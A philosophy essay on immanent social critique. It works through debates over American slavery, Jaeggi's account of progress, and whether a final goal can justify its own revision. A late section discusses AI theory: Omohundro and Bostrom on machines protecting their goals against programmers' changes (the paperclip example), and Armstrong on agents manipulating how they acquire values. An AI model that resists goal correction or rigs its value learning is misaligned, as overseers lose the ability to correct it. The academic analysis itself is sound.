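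The case of the Handmaid seems to show that the standards of a social role do not by themselves give one reason to follow them, but it is less clear that the same holds for the standards of agency. A Handmaid can consider her role from outside and ask whether she has any reason to play it, whereas anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating as one. Enoch's side can reply that this only shows agency is very hard to leave. Whichever side is right, a critic of society gains little, because people can and do ask whether they should live in the kind of society they have.

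One argument in *Oppressive Forms of Life* relies on perhaps the most promising constitutive norm, that members who share a norm must have at least some authority to challenge one another's reading of it. If a dominant group alone decided what a form of life was for, it could never be mistaken about this, and its decisions would not be norms for anyone else. But such a group might not mind losing a shared norm as long as others obeyed its decisions, and Enoch's question would then apply to the group.

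*Oppressive Forms of Life* does not treat the argument as sufficient. A critic who does not want to take sides openly can appeal to the challenges that the oppressed would rationally raise if they were less marginalized, but this appeal is open to Hegel's objection to contract theories.

### Practices as shared understanding

Schafer (2022), in *Practical Understanding, Rationality, and Social Critique*, develops another constitutive standard, drawn from Kant. He says that people in any social practice share a sense of what to do. This sense must include some idea of why they do these things, so that they are motivated, and some idea of how to do them when circumstances change. Schafer calls this shared practical understanding, and holds that every practice aims at it by its nature. A critic can therefore ask how well a practice enables its members to understand what they are doing and to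 act effectively on that understanding.

This covers several familiar complaints. One is that people may treat an arrangement as natural when their own choices keep it going. If families leave the housework to women only because everyone thinks nature assigned it to them, the custom survives because they misunderstand why they follow it. Schafer also counts powerlessness and indifference to one's own life as failures of practical understanding, since such people cannot see their actions as effective or worthwhile. He adds a complaint from the American philosopher Sally Haslanger that the prevailing outlook in the United States gives people few means of understanding the lives of poor women and women of colour, which shows that a society can create a social position and leave people unable to make sense of it.

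A pyramid scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, looks like a counterexample because it works only if recruits do not understand it. Schafer replies that the organizers still have to tell recruits what to do and why, so a critic can hold the scheme to a concern it already relies on. A member may still answer that they do not care about practical understanding, which Schafer considers irrational but not impossible. He concedes that his model is open to a version of Enoch's objection, but argues that this does not matter as long as nobody expects immanent critique to be irresistible.

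The pyramid scheme is a harder case for Schafer than this suggests. Its organisers understand it perfectly well but have no motive to share their understanding. A practice can also be both cruel and transparent, as when a regime persecutes a minority efficiently and for reasons it openly states. Schafer raises a similar worry about totalitarian states, whose main fault seems to be how they treat people. He answers that practical understanding includes what people actually do, so the abuse could count as a failure of understanding. But the persecuting regime succeeds in acting on its understanding. To condemn it, Schafer needs the further claim, which he has defended elsewhere, that Kant's moral law follows from the aim of practical understanding.

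Rachel Fraser's criticism applies less to Schafer than to other immanent critics because he never rejects external standards. He wrote his draft a year before her paper, and he thinks external criticism is often the most appropriate kind. He wants critics to reason with people and not only about them. His standard suits that purpose better than the norms of chess do, because a person who asks why she should change a practice is already trying to understand what to do. However, she may be satisfied with an answer that the critic finds appalling.

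### Interests in place of standards

In reply to Rachel Fraser, O'Connor denies that we should model the normative significance of a critique on the rationality of an agent, so he does not need societies to be agents. He grounds the force of critique in the practical interests of people who live within a particular social system. On his account, an immanent critic applies fitting, normatively charged terms to the way a society is organised, rather than applying principles to facts. This changes how people see the society in a way that connects her diagnosis to action.

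Grounding critique in interests has a clear advantage over grounding it in accepted standards. The woman with the matching socks can escape her standard by ceasing to endorse it, but an exhausted mother in Nancy Fraser's example needs rest whatever standards she endorses. Interests also depend on history. Someone without land in a wage economy has an interest in finding a job that a peasant with his own farm may not have. A critic who appeals to such interests is therefore relying on particular features of the society, as the tradition requires.

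But the mother's employer has a practical interest in long hours. If interests give critique its force, the same society supports both her complaint and his resistance to it. A critic who says that his interest should give way needs a principle about whose interests count and how much, and Rachel Fraser can ask where that principle gets its authority. Charged words do not settle the matter either. The critic may call the mother's unpaid care "exploitation" while the employer calls it "devotion", and people have to judge whether she is being wronged to decide which word fits. O'Connor's proposal is stronger when the critic is speaking to the mother, because it can give her a reason to join others in demanding shorter hours, even if it gives her employer no reason to grant them.

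A more radical response refuses Rachel Fraser's demand for an account of where immanent standards get their authority. *Immanent Critique as Self-Transformative Practice* describes a tradition running from Hegel's *Phenomenology* to the American philosopher John Dewey, in which "immanent" describes how a critic works and not where her standard is located. Critics in this tradition need no model to justify what they do, because critical practice can transform any model they apply. This fairly describes a lot of good criticism, since people often learn what is wrong with their standards only by using them. But the response still gives an employer no reason to accept the transformed standard.

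### What is left of immanent critique

Rachel Fraser ends with some options for immanent critics. They could evaluate without saying what anyone ought to do. But an assassin who learns that she is a bad shot has not learned whether to take shooting lessons, because she still needs to know whether she ought to be an assassin. They could also give up criticism and only predict and explain crises. Fraser finds a third option most promising, which is to keep diagnosing practical contradictions without claiming that the diagnosis gets its authority from within the society.

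Immanent critics would lose less by this than she suggests. She takes their ban on external standards to require that a critic's account of a principle's authority make "some load-bearing appeal" to the society's history. The British rule of keeping left meets that requirement, even though its authority also depends on the general principle that people should not endanger one another. A critic could similarly hold that needless exhaustion counts against any way of organising work, and use Nancy Fraser's analysis to show that a particular economy keeps producing it. The critic would have to defend the general principle as any moral philosopher would, but could still insist that people cannot tell from the principle alone what to change.

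Rachel Fraser's first argument does not apply to individual people, because they are agents and do go wrong if they pursue an end in a way that defeats it. Her second argument applies to individuals as much as to societies. If someone's conduct conflicts with a standard they accept, they can change the conduct or give up the standard, and merely accepting the standard gives them no reason to prefer changing the conduct.

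## When a standard and a practice conflict, which should change?

Before their Civil War, Americans argued for decades about whether to change a standard they professed or the practice that violated it. In the Declaration of Independence (1776), their leaders declared that all men are created equal and have a right to liberty. By 1860 Americans held almost four million people in slavery. Some clauses of the Constitution of 1787 plainly concerned slavery, though it does not contain the word "slave". They gave states seats in Congress for three fifths of the people they enslaved, stopped Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and required states to return people who had escaped from "service or labour" in another state.

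### Four answers to American slavery

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney interpreted the standard to fit the practice. Scott, an enslaved man who had lived with his owner on free soil, sued for his freedom. Taney ruled that no descendant of enslaved Africans could be a US citizen, so Scott could not sue in a federal court. Taney admitted that the words of the Declaration of Independence "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But if they did, he reasoned, the signers' conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent with the principles they asserted", and he thought the signers too honourable for that. He concluded that they had never meant to include Black people.

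An interpreter who reasons like this will never find hypocrisy, because whenever people break a standard he can infer that it did not cover the case. Taney's history was also poor. Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, had written a passage for the Declaration that condemned the king for keeping open a market "where MEN should be bought & sold". Congress cut the passage, but it suggests that Jefferson, who wrote "all men", counted enslaved people as men. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent that free Black men could vote in five of the original states before there was a Constitution.

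William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator*, agreed with Taney that the Constitution protected slavery, and concluded that Americans should get rid of the Constitution. He called it "a covenant with death", burned a copy in public on 4 July 1854, and wanted the free states to leave the Union. But he still accepted the Declaration, and said he was an abolitionist because he believed in its principle of equality.

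Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838, shared Garrison's view of the Constitution until about 1851. In a speech in Rochester on 5 July 1852, he told his white listeners that the Fourth of July was their holiday and not his, but he also urged them to stand by the principles of the Declaration and called the Constitution a "glorious liberty document". He defended this reading in Glasgow in 1860. He argued that Americans had adopted the text, not its drafters' private intentions, and that the text begins "We the people" with no mention of colour. He also claimed that the three-fifths clause penalised slave states, because they would have gained seats in Congress by freeing the people they held. Finally, he invoked a rule of legal interpretation that if a law can have either an innocent or a wicked meaning, the reader must choose the innocent one.

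A reader can apply that rule only if she already knows that slavery is wicked, so Douglass's reading depends partly on a moral judgement he brings to the text. He was open about this, saying that the South had made the Constitution bend to slavery and that the North should now make it bend to freedom.

Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the slaveholding Confederacy, gave a fourth answer in 1861. Taney had denied that Jefferson and most leading statesmen of Jefferson's time thought slavery wrong in principle, but Stephens conceded it. Stephens said they had been mistaken to think the races equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea.

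| | "All men are created equal" | The Constitution | Slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taney | True, but does not cover Black people | Protects slavery and should stay | Stays |
| Garrison | True of everyone | Protects slavery and should go | Ends |
| Douglass | True of everyone | Gives slavery no protection if read properly | Ends |
| Stephens | False | Should give way to one that protects slavery openly | Stays |

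Each row is consistent, so a demand for coherence cannot decide among them.

### Explaining the old failure

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre proposed a stricter test for traditions of thought that reach a crisis because they can no longer solve their problems by their own standards. He thought a successor is justified if it solves those problems, explains why the old view could not, and keeps some basic continuity with what people in the tradition already believed. In an earlier essay, he used the example of Galileo, whose work made it possible to tell a coherent story about where late medieval science had gone wrong.

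Garrison does well on explanation. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia would not have joined a union that threatened slavery, so the others bargained with them, and that bargain explains why Congress had since done so little against slavery. Douglass has more trouble here. He said the clause about escaped workers fitted people who owed labour under a contract, and that a slave could owe nothing because he could not make a contract. But James Madison's notes of the convention record that the delegates who proposed the clause spoke of "fugitive slaves". Douglass does better on continuity, because he asks Americans to give up less of what they believe.

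Douglass and Garrison also disagreed about which answer would solve the problem. Douglass said Garrison's plan was like clearing one's conscience by jumping from a pirate ship into the longboat and leaving the captives on board. Garrison's followers replied that northern soldiers and northern courts kept slavery going, so slaveholders could not survive without the Union. This disagreement is about facts, and MacIntyre's test at least shows which facts matter. But MacIntyre does not say how to weigh a better explanation against greater continuity.

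Stephens also claimed to explain the old failure. He said the founders had built on sand because they believed in equality, and that the truth about race, like truths in the sciences, had been slow to develop. He offered a solution and an explanation, and he could claim some continuity because the Confederates copied most of the old Constitution. His revision fails because his theory of race is false. MacIntyre could accept this, since a false theory cannot explain the old failure, but then the form of a revision is not enough to justify it.

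Charles Taylor asks only whether the move from one view to another reduces error. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he says one can show this by pointing out that the move resolves a contradiction, clears up a confusion, or takes account of something the earlier view ignored. In a related essay, he imagines someone who walks into a room and seems to see a pink elephant. She rubs her eyes, looks again, and trusts the second look more because she knows, without needing a general theory of perception, that looking carefully corrects mistakes.

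Douglass made an argument of this kind in Rochester. He said that Virginia could put a Black man to death for seventy-two crimes, and a white man for only two of them. Legislators don't pass criminal laws for cattle, so Virginia's were treating enslaved people as responsible beings when they punished them and as property when they sold them. Someone who notices this and stops regarding people as property has corrected a confusion. Stephens could not point to a comparable mistake in the belief that Black people are human beings with rights.

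By Taylor's test, Garrison and Douglass were right about slavery and Taney and Stephens were wrong. The test is much less help with the two abolitionists' disagreement about the Constitution, because both had removed the same error and were arguing about a legal text. It also has little force against a slaveholder who grants that his slaves are responsible people and does not care. Taylor thinks such opponents are rare. He observes that even people who commit atrocities usually plead special circumstances and do not openly reject the ban on murder. He is probably right about most defenders of slavery, who wrote at length about why Black people were an exception.

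### Progress as learning

Rahel Jaeggi wants a test that needs no prior knowledge of what is right. She develops it in *Progress and Regression* (English translation 2025), which builds on her account of forms of life as attempts to solve problems. In *Norm Smuggling*, a review of the book, Ebner-Landy explains one of Jaeggi's motives. People often accuse autocrats of democratic backsliding while rejecting the idea of progress. Jaeggi thinks this is a kind of bad faith, because regression and progress are paired concepts and these people rely on one while disowning the other.

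Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, a summary of the book's argument, holds that societies change for the better by moving away from problems rather than towards a destination. She compares the usual idea of progress to climbing a mountain, where a hiker measures her progress by how far she still has to go. She thinks technology shows that this picture is misleading. Whoever invented the wheel was not trying to build a racing car. People solved one problem, their solution created another, and they went on from there. Jaeggi therefore reverses the usual order of explanation, arguing that we find out what is good by making progress and can recognise progress without knowing beforehand what is good.

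Jaeggi judges whether a change is progress by how it comes about. If someone woke up able to fly, she says, it would be odd to call this progress at flying, because the person would have learned nothing. As in her earlier book, Jaeggi looks at second-order problems and blocked learning, and asks whether a society has "learned to learn". If a farming society suffers regular droughts and never builds storehouses, its progress depends on whether it can overcome whatever keeps it from building them, not on whether it gets through the next famine.

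Taney's ruling fits her description of regression fairly well. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives had refused to discuss antislavery petitions, and southern postmasters held back abolitionist mail. Taney then closed the federal courts to Black litigants and denied that Congress could keep slavery out of the territories. Each step made it harder for Americans to find out what was wrong and fix it. Garrison and Douglass, by contrast, kept the debate open, and Douglass publicly revised his position.

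Americans used parts of both men's answers, but only after a civil war. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the Fourteenth overturned Taney's ruling on citizenship in 1868. Americans had to change the Constitution's text, which suggests that Garrison had read it correctly, but they used its own amendment procedure and kept the Union, as Douglass had wanted. The Thirteenth Amendment still permitted forced labour as a punishment for crime, and southern states were soon leasing prisoners, most of them Black, to private employers. By Jaeggi's distinction, those states had given up slavery in law without learning to treat the complaints of Black workers as evidence that something was wrong.

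### Can learning do without a goal?

In 2025 the journal *Analyse & Kritik* published a symposium on Jaeggi's book, in which several contributors doubted that anyone can recognise learning from its form alone. We say a student has learned biology because she has come to believe things that are true. Likewise, if Americans learned that slavery was wrong, it was wrong before they learned it. That fact, not the process of learning, seems to make abolition an improvement. Opponents of immigration also claim to have learned from experience, and people who reject that claim usually argue that the opponents' conclusions are false or unjust.

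One contributor gives a much harsher example, the Wannsee Conference of 1942, where Nazi officials used what they had learned to plan the murder of millions. American slaveholders learned too, and many cotton planters kept daily records of how much each enslaved person picked and used the records to demand more.

Jaeggi's contribution to the symposium is an opening statement and does not reply to the other papers, but it contains the beginnings of an answer. She says that getting a broken practice to work again is not enough, because regressive solutions could pass that test. Learning also has to give people a more comprehensive view of their situation and rid them of self-deception. She could therefore say that the planters did not meet this requirement, because although they learned a great deal about picking cotton, they refused to learn anything from the people who picked it.

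This is a good reply to a planter who tells himself that his slaves are content. But another planter might know exactly how his slaves suffer and think it does not matter. Since he has not overlooked a fact, Jaeggi can say he has failed to learn only by assuming that the suffering of enslaved people counts against slavery, which is what the argument was about.

Jaeggi might object that this asks for a neutral description of learning, which she never promised. She classes progress with thick concepts, such as cruelty and exploitation, which describe and evaluate at once. When we call an act cruel, we can't separate the description from the disapproval. This explains why her account of learning is evaluative, but it does not show that her evaluations are correct. Stephens also used evaluative language and thought he was reporting a discovery.

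Another contributor, drawing on John Dewey, would include the values in the definition of progress. On this view, a society makes progress when its members become more satisfied with it on reflection, provided that they are well informed and treat one another as equals. Slavery clearly fails this test, but the test already assumes equality, so it cannot give Stephens a reason to accept equality.

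A further objection to the contrast between solving problems and pursuing goals is that people often set goals because they have problems. Governments set targets for carbon emissions because they have a problem with the climate, and abolitionists made emancipation their goal because they had a problem with slavery. Jaeggi can accept this, since she rejects only a final goal laid down in advance. A more sympathetic paper in the symposium describes how goals can arise along the way, using slavery as its example. In ancient Greece, it argues, male citizens came to prize freedom as a standing that they shared and their slaves lacked. People who lacked that standing later wanted it for themselves. Freedom became an aim only once people had a word for what slaves were denied.

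That seems to be the most defensible version of her view. It also makes the theory less formal than it looked, because it is hard to say what was regressive about Taney's ruling without mentioning liberty, which Americans already had as a goal by 1857.

Wiersma (2026), in *Progress, Objectivism, and Philosophy of History*, argues that to say what counts as a successful procedure for solving second-order problems, Jaeggi must either commit herself to a form of objectivism or accept a progressive reading of history. Objectivism would give her an external standard, because it holds that some ways of learning are better whatever anyone thinks. If she instead holds that they are better because history has led to them, she has to show that history was moving in the right direction. The first option seems to have fewer drawbacks. A critic could hold, as an objective principle, that the experience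 of people whom a practice harms is evidence against it, and learn everything else from the practice.

### Whose story of progress?

Earlier critical theorists mostly chose the second option, and Amy Allen's objection to Honneth's measures of progress is part of a wider attack on that choice. She distinguishes progress as a goal for the future from progress as a fact about the past. Habermas and Honneth, she argues, base their hopes for the future on a history in which Europe has learned the most, and colonial governments told much the same story when they claimed to be educating the people they ruled. Allen wants critical theorists to keep progress as an aim but give up this self-congratulatory history. She can still condemn slavery everywhere, because her target was a Eurocentric logic of history, though Azmanova notes that readers often took her to be rejecting universal values altogether.

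The history of abolition gives her a good example. The French government abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794, only after enslaved people in Saint-Domingue had risen in 1791 and forced it to act. The familiar account instead credits Europeans and Americans with gradually coming to see that slavery contradicted their principles. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, but the people of Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti, where slavery stayed illegal. One contributor to the symposium argues that moral change has a direction, since no society that has given up slavery wants it back, but the French case is a counterexample. It also shows that we have to ask *whose* experience a society is supposed to have learned from, because the planters wanted slavery back and the people they had enslaved did not.

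Jaeggi shares much of Allen's worry. She rejects the idea of a single path on which some societies are ahead and others behind, and allows for many ways of learning. On her view, a critic can compare Europe with its own past and say that it regressed when it turned to fascism, without ranking it against anywhere else. Wiersma thinks this avoids Allen's objections, since Jaeggi does not have to claim that one form of life is superior to another.

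Some of the symposium's contributors are less sure. If a critic says that Swedish women gained from a change that has not happened in Pakistan, she is comparing the two countries, even if unwillingly. They think she should accept this, because judging that one country treats women worse does not entitle another to invade it. Similarly, an adult who reads better than a seven-year-old does not feel entitled to take over the child's school by force. This analogy is flawed because it casts other societies as children, which is the picture Allen objects to, but the contributors' main point still holds. A person who calls slavery wrong has to say that a slaveholding society is worse in that respect than one without slavery, and therefore that Haiti was ahead of the United States in that respect in 1810.

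The German philosopher Marc Rölli raises a related suspicion, that immanent critics bring in assumptions about history or human nature without noticing. Douglass made both kinds of assumption. He ended his Rochester speech by taking hope from what he saw as the tendencies of the age, such as the spread of trade and knowledge. These were unsafe to rely on, since the cotton trade had enriched the slaveholders. He also said that everyone "beneath the canopy of heaven" knows that slavery is wrong *for him*. This is a claim about human nature, but he stated it openly and it is hard to dispute. Rölli's criticism is serious when an assumption is hidden, but other people can check an assumption once a critic states it.

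### Who interprets the standard?

Taney considered only what white Americans in 1776 had understood by "all men", but some Black Americans at the time read such words as covering everyone. In January 1777, Prince Hall and other Black petitioners told the Massachusetts legislature that they had a natural right to freedom in common with all other men. In 1781, Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, sued for her freedom and won, after the state had adopted a constitution stating that all men are born free and equal.

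The slaveholding South was an extreme case of what Stahl calls an oppressive form of life, one whose subordinated members have no say in its purpose. Enslaved people did much of the South's work and lived under its laws, but they could not vote or testify against a white person, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read. In his decision, Taney both ruled on what the nation's standard meant and barred Black Americans from arguing about it in federal court. Jaeggi's test gives the wrong result here if one asks only the people in charge, because they thought the abolitionists were the problem.

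A critic can therefore require that the people a standard governs be able to contest its meaning. Taney's reading would almost certainly fail this requirement. But he would reject it, because he did not count Black Americans among the people whose reading mattered. Stahl's argument that members of a practice must be able to challenge one another does not fully refute him, since he could say that enslaved people were subject to the nation's rules without being members of the nation.

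Taney had a particular difficulty, however, because the Declaration's signers also held that governments derive their just powers "from the consent of the governed". Enslaved people were certainly governed, as Virginia's seventy-two crimes made clear, even if one can argue about whom the signers meant by "men". Americans had professed a standard that bears on who should interpret their standards. A critic of a caste society whose members have never claimed to rule by consent could not appeal to such a standard, and would have to defend the principle of consent herself.

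Even a fair hearing would not have settled every question. Charles Lenox Remond, a Black abolitionist from Massachusetts, sided with Garrison and debated Douglass about the Constitution in 1857. Martin Delany, who had once edited a newspaper with Douglass, thought Black Americans should consider leaving the country and building a nation elsewhere. Douglass, Remond and Delany all rejected Taney's reading of who had rights, but they disagreed about whether the republic was worth repairing.

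## Can a final goal supply the criteria for its own revision?

Opponents of slavery could use the Declaration to criticise the Constitution, and they could use the Declaration's words about consent to criticise Taney's reading of "all men". In both cases they judged one standard by another, but someone examining a final goal may have only the goal itself to judge it by.

### The case that it cannot

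David Hume gave the classic reason for thinking that nobody can argue for or against a final goal. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that reason can correct a desire in two ways. A man may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes good, and stop longing for it when he learns that it doesn't. Or he may give up a way of getting something when he learns that it won't work. Hume thinks the mistake in both cases is a false belief, and that a desire resting on no false belief is not contrary to reason. His notorious example is someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

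The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and notes that some philosophers consider it the whole of practical rationality. If they are right, people can reason badly about how to reach a final goal but not about whether to have it. Their final goals can still change, but not for reasons.

Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn a stronger conclusion. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical scales on which they rank outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will*. He reasons that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent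 them from changing. Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will often change its subgoals as it learns.

His stock example is a machine that values nothing but paperclips. Suppose its programmers offer to make it value staples instead, and it expects these results:

| | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its goal | 100 | 0 |
| It changes its goal | 5 | 500 |

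The machine scores both rows by its current goal, under which staples have no value, so keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth 5. After the change it would rate the second row far above the first, but it has no reason to use that later rating now, just as a pacifist has no reason to take a pill that would make him enjoy war.

### When an agent would change its goal anyway

Bostrom lists four kinds of exception. An agent may give itself the goal of keeping promises for its own sake, because others may trust it only if they can see that it has that goal. It may change its goals to please or frustrate people who care what those goals are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It may also save memory by deleting a part of its goal that would almost never affect its choices.

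Omohundro's later paper, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds cases in which hardship could lead a system to accept changes to its goals. A chess robot would normally resist learning to value checkers, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might let an advertiser pay to change its goals, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones if the alternative was destruction.

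In nearly all these cases the agent still judges the change by its old goal. If the programmers will scrap the paperclip machine unless it comes to value staples as well, it might expect 40 paperclips if it agrees and none if it refuses. It agrees in order to get the 40 paperclips, and has found nothing wrong with valuing paperclips alone. The agent that wants to become compassionate is different, because its goal calls for a change in what it values. But that goal already specifies what will replace it, so the agent is carrying out its goal rather than revising it.

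*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the conclusion to allow for these exceptions, saying that a rational paperclip maximiser will "by default" want to stop anyone from tampering with its goals.

### Would giving up the goal be irrational?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They claim that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it currently has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not a failure of this kind.

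In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She doesn't press it. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she has no goal that requires her to continue, so on the paper's view she has never been irrational. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she had to keep the goal to get one.

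The paper anticipates this reply, arguing that when the means is the goal itself, rationality does not forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail, because the agent fails only after it no longer has the goal. This resembles Rachel Fraser's point that the woman in matching socks can become coherent by dropping her standard. But Marian has to decide while she still holds her own standard.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. A man who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. Southan's example of Ronya, who gives up her goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her, probably involves a conditional desire of this kind. If she declines cake on Tuesday because she no longer wants any, she has made no mistake,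 even by the standards she held on Monday. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on caring about it, she acts against her own aim by not pressing the button.

Let V₀ be the agent's present scale of value, Vₜ its scale at a later time *t*, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The paperclip machine maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), so it protects its goal. Another agent might maximise the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), judging each future by the goal it will have then. One participant in the discussion points out that such an agent would immediately give itself goals that were very easy to achieve. So letting the new standard judge the change is no better than letting the old one judge it. An immanent critic who says that people will see the merits of a new norm once they have adopted it is using the new standard as the test, and the man who approved of his own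 brainwashing also passes that test.

Southan concedes that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and says the paper does not predict what any agent will do. Even if the paper's argument succeeds, it shows only that Marian may drop her goal without error. It gives her no reason to drop it, let alone to replace it with any particular goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans do not have a single utility function, and that an AI obsessed with one goal could succeed only in a very small niche. This prediction about which agents will flourish may well be right. Agents with many values can use one value to criticise another, as someone seeking reflective equilibrium does. But that does not show how a final goal could supply the criteria for its own revision, and an agent with many values may also want to keep them. For example,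 a woman who cares about honesty and kindness has good reason to refuse a pill that would remove both.

### Deliberating about ends

Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. Several philosophers had already based a reply to Hume on this uncertainty.

Aristotle says that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, does not deliberate about whether to heal. This is commonly read to mean that we deliberate only about means. In "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai objected that the choice of a means is rarely purely technical, because it usually requires people to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. The British philosopher David Wiggins argued in "Deliberation and Practical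 Reason" (1975) that Aristotle's phrase covers the parts of an end as well as the means to it, so a person may deliberate about what would count as achieving the end.

Suppose a man wants to spend his retirement well. Nothing counts as a means to this until he has a better idea of what he is after. He thinks about travelling, realises that what attracts him is talking to people who live differently, and decides to learn Italian and spend his summers with his wife's relatives near Naples. He did not infer this plan from a definition of a good retirement, and he did not want it beforehand.

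The American philosopher Henry Richardson called this step specification. One specifies an end by adding relevant clauses, such as where, when, how and with whom to pursue it, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Richardson proposed that people judge a specification by how well it coheres with everything else they aim at.

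This answers Hume on one point, since the man has reasoned about a final end without treating it as a means to something else. But the definition also limits what specification can do. If the man concluded that it did not matter how he spent his retirement, he would be giving up the end, because many outcomes that satisfied the new view would violate the old one. And if he had to choose between Italian and gardening, both of which might be good ways to spend a retirement, he would have to consult his other aims. Richardson allows for this. He also thinks people can revise final ends more deeply by seeking coherence among them, but the criteria then come from the whole set of ends rather than the one under revision.

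### Pursuing a value one grasps only in part

In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who want to acquire a value they do not yet have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music-appreciation class even though classical music bores her. The student thinks the music has something worth hearing but cannot say what, and she may need the prospect of a good grade to stay awake. Yet she would think she had failed if a good grade were all she got from the class.

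Callard says the student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value she cannot yet fully appreciate. These reasons rest partly on things she already cares about, such as the grade, and partly on the value of music. As she learns to listen, she depends less on the grade.

Callard faces the same dilemma as the immanent critic. If the student's new love of music follows from her old values, she hasn't really changed what she values, but if it doesn't, the change looks arbitrary. Callard answers that the old values don't have to justify the new one. The student measures her present self against the listener she hopes to become, rather than measuring that listener against her present self.

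Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which someone who does not particularly like children decides to have a child because she expects to love her own. He suggests that she may have wanted all along to become a person who cares about someone else for that person's sake, or that she wants to be a parent and a change of goals comes with the role. Both explanations trace the new final goal to an older one. Callard's account also covers a person who has only an inkling of what is good about being a parent.

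Callard's account does not explain how to tell a good inkling from a bad one. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he only half understands what the group has to offer, rely on people who claim to understand it, and later find that he loves it. The music student has a partial check, because she can notice that a theme has come back in a minor key, which is true whether or not she enjoys it. But hearing more in the music does not prove that it is worth hearing. Callard explains how someone could reason her way towards a new value, if there is a value to find.

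### Motives, formulations and goals

People who say that a goal has led to its own revision may mean that the goal gave someone a reason to acquire new motives, that she corrected her formulation of it, or that she replaced the goal itself.

Parfit's examples of a change of motives include an imagined writer, Kate, who believes that her own happiness is what is good for her. She cares so much about her books that she sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed. If she cared less, she would avoid these collapses, but she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. The goal of being happy therefore gives her a reason to keep a desire that sometimes makes her act against that goal.

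In another of Parfit's cases, a driver breaks down in a desert and offers a stranger a reward to take him home. He cannot pay until they arrive, and he cannot lie convincingly. If he cares only for himself, he will not pay once he is safe, and the stranger can see this and drives on. He would have been better off becoming someone who keeps promises at his own expense. Parfit says that a theory of self-interest does not fail in its own terms when it implies that people should become less self-interested. The new motive is still an improvement by the theory's standard. Bostrom's agent that gives itself the goal of keeping promises is in much the same position as the driver.

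As an example of correcting a formulation, suppose a trustee's final goal is to do what a donor intended. Her will leaves money for "the young musicians of the town". He is 60 per cent confident that she meant children taking lessons, but she may have meant professionals early in their careers. Spending the money on the right group is worth 100, and spending it on the wrong group is worth nothing. He can also pay 5 for a search of her letters that is certain to settle the question.

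| | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Spend the money on children now | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Search the letters first | 100 − 5 = 95 |

He should search, and should do so at any cost below 40. If the letters might mislead him, and he would identify the right group with probability *r*, the search is worth 100*r* − 5, which is better than acting now if *r* is above 0.65. Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in standard models, though those models assume that nobody values ignorance for its own sake. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro likewise expects self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals. For example, a machine meant to play both chess and checkers has to know how to weigh one against the other.

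So an agent that protects its goals can still have a strong reason to find out what they are, but it must not be able to choose the answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) studies agents that manipulate the process by which they acquire their values. Suppose the trustee could persuade the donor's widower to say that she meant professionals, who are easier to find. The trustee gains by this if the widower's word determines his goal, but not if it is only evidence of what she meant, because he can't learn her intentions from an answer he has rigged. Armstrong shows that agents can avoid the problem entirely if they use probabilities over the possible utility functions in this way, though he adds that nobody yet knows how to build general agents with these features.

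Replacing a goal is harder to justify from within, since the new goal permits outcomes that the old one, correctly understood, ruled out. Studying the donor's letters will never give the trustee a reason to stop caring what she intended.

Immanent critics can correct how a society understands or pursues its goal. If a society has misunderstood what its ideal of achievement covers, they can show this by asking what people were trying to reward. They can also show, as Parfit does, that people would serve their goal better by caring less directly about it. But most of them promise to replace the goal. Jaeggi, for example, proposes a norm found nowhere in the old society, rather than a better reading of the rules its members already had.

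### When the terms of a goal no longer fit the world

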